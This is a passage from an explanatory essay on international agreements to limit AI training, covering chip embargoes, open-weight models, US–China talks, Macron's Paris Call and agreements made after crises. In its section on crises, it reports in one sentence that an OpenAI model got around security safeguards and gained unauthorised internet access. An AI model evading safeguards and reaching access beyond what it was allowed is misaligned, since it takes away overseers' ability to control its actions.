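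Governments may find it hard to agree in time. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much training is too much, which leaves governments much like the groups that failed in Barrett and Dannenberg's study. Negotiators can agree on a limit such as 10²⁴ FLOP, but slightly exceeding it will probably not trigger a disaster, so fear of disaster would not keep governments below it as it would with a known natural threshold.

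### Chips as leverage

A coalition that controlled the supply of chips could put strong pressure on countries that did not join. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones. The coalition would need fewer members to reach a tipping point than the 120 in the earlier example, because a handful of suppliers could impose most of the penalty from the first day.

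An embargo on chip sales to non-parties would also target the restricted activity itself, as the ozone treaty's ban on trading CFCs did. Members would lose sales, and chip companies would lobby against the embargo. But a member that sold chips to a non-party might be equipping a rival, so its government would have its own reason to keep the embargo.

Taiwan probably could not sign the agreement, because China would object to anything that treated Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear material, under which Taiwan considers itself bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admits inspectors through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

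A state that refuses to take part can get around an embargo by smuggling chips through third countries, as Koonin notes states have done under other export controls, by learning to make its own, or by renting computers abroad. The US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November 2026, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

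This dispute reveals a problem for the draft, which needs China to help guard the world's chip supply. American controls aimed at China may slow its developers now, but they also give it a reason to build its own supply. The more it succeeds, the less pressure an American embargo can put on it to join an agreement. If China stayed out, it could also sell chips to other countries outside the agreement.

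Open-weight models also weaken the leverage. Their developers publish the trained system, so anyone with suitable computers can run or change it. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 systems had used more computing than the draft would allow, and many of them were open. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could stop people from using the open ones. Koonin adds that a company unhappy with supervision could publish its models or leave the country.

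A published AI system gives a non-party a starting point. It also makes the members' offer of supervised access less valuable, because a government can download a good system for free. The non-party would still need chips to run many copies. The embargo would therefore most hinder a state trying to build a new frontier system, which is the kind of state the members most need to stop, and would least hinder one that only wants to adapt an old system.

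### A deal between Washington and Beijing

In a paper for the Hoover Institution, as Koonin summarises it, the historian Niall Ferguson draws on the history of nuclear brinkmanship and calls for a rapid move to détente between the United States and China, built on AI arms control.

The American government has repeatedly rejected outside control of AI. In September 2025, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A year later, after the heads of several AI companies urged slower development, Trump called people who wanted a slowdown hypocrites, according to the South Korean news site OhmyNews. In November 2026, he told a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any global regulation that might restrain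 AI. Interfax-Ukraine reports that he also called AI almost entirely good, with some bad elements that needed careful handling.

Leading technology executives agreed to Trump's White House accord in September 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes the accord as mainly self-regulation. Because it is voluntary, American companies can back out, which gives China little reason to hold back its own companies.

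China has been less blunt. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for its foreign ministry, responded to the calls for a slowdown by saying that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition only get in the way of sound global governance. OhmyNews took this as a dismissal. Guo did not offer to stop, but he was criticising rivalry more than limits. When Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure AI always remained under human control, according to Global Times.

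The United States and China have at least begun to talk. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares their announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The White House said the next exchange would take place by November. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

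Afterwards Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Koonin recommends similar, narrow agreements in place of a general treaty. They would cover weapons that act without human control, AI that designs biological or chemical weapons, and AI attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. Such rules are easier to agree on because a state gives up little by accepting them, but for the same reason, its acceptance is weak evidence that it would also accept a limit on training.

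The best evidence for a great-power deal is that the United States and the Soviet Union backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty while they were rivals. They also started small, with a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. The new incident channel could be a similar beginning, but the nine years between those two steps would be a long time in AI development.

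Two things make agreement on AI harder. First, the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the superpowers keep their weapons, whereas a cap on training would bind them more than anyone. The United States would also lose its lead, as Scher and colleagues admit, so China would probably have to offer something in exchange. Second, each government would need to be nearly certain that the other had stopped, and a channel for reporting accidents cannot provide that. Nothing the two governments have announced would let either inspect the other's data centres.

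### A coalition of other countries

Countries without a leading AI company have been more willing to sign agreements on AI. The Council of Europe, Europe's main human rights body, has a convention on AI and human rights that comes closest to binding international law on the subject. OhmyNews reports that the European Union ratified it in May 2026. The United States signed it in 2024 but has not ratified it, and China is not eligible to join. The convention also does not provide for monitoring AI research and development.

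On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France held a video meeting on AI safety with other leaders, researchers and company heads. It produced the Paris Call, which says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The first governments to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Japan and Britain took part but were not on that list. Nor were China or the United States, which sent Bessent. By the time of a United Nations summit in Barbados later that month, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

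The signatories of Macron's Paris Call want independent evaluations of the most advanced models and faster warnings about serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed, and promised ways to shut down their models. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French communiqué gives no timetable and no penalties. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the call lacked enforcement power.

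Macron told the Barbados summit that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to sell in the signatories' markets. Because companies want European customers, this could work even if Washington and Beijing didn't change their policies. But it would also invite the kind of retaliation that made Europe suspend its charge on foreign airlines' emissions. The Paris Call asks companies to test and report on their systems, so even perfect compliance would not limit how capable those systems became.

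The coalition could have more leverage through chips. The Netherlands is home to the chip-equipment maker ASML, and Japan makes other essential equipment. A few such countries could in principle refuse to supply anyone who ignored a limit on AI training. But they rely on the United States for protection and trade, which Washington could easily threaten to withdraw. The Paris Call does not use this leverage.

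The United Nations has sought even less. In Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”* notes that the summit was not meant to produce a treaty or binding rules. A UN official there said that rich countries have about 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six. Some governments could therefore agree to strict rules but be unable to carry them out.

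Philip Zelikow, Eric Schmidt and two co-authors propose a different sort of coalition in a 2024 paper, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*. Koonin quotes their view that past arms control is "not a very good template for this problem". In their coalition, governments and companies would work together to assess threats and prepare countermeasures, on a scale with few precedents. They would not need the consent of those who refuse limits, because they would prepare for whatever those parties build. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, since some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may stay much cheaper than the defence against them. But countries could pursue both approaches, starting on a defensive coalition while they argue about a limit on training.

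### Consent after a crisis

Governments sometimes agree quickly after a fright. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, the superpowers had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, states adopted conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and helping one another respond. These changes were real but modest. The test ban still allowed underground tests, and the Chernobyl conventions did not require anyone to close a reactor.

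AI has already had some smaller scares. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Business Standard. The White House accord and the incident channel with China date from the same month, but the incident may not have caused either, since company leaders were already calling for a slowdown. The accord is a set of promises and the channel is a hotline, and neither limits what anyone may train.

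The companies went somewhat further. On 30 November, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted this. OpenAI said its own pause had made it lose ground to competitors, and called for common standards so that careful companies would not lose out. Like DuPont with CFCs, companies in that position have a selfish reason to support regulation, provided it also binds their rivals.

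A larger accident might change more minds, but not necessarily in favour of a treaty. If one country's system harmed another country, the victim might mistake the accident for an attack and try harder to get ahead in AI. A bad enough accident could leave nobody able to negotiate. Systems trained before a ban would still exist afterwards, so Scher and colleagues warn that governments would have to control how people used AI as well as how they trained it.

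For these reasons they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, so that inspectors and a treaty text are ready when governments want them. But inspection gets harder the longer governments wait. If efficiency triples every year, a project that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 370 in three years. Intelligence agencies could probably find the larger project but might well miss the smaller one.
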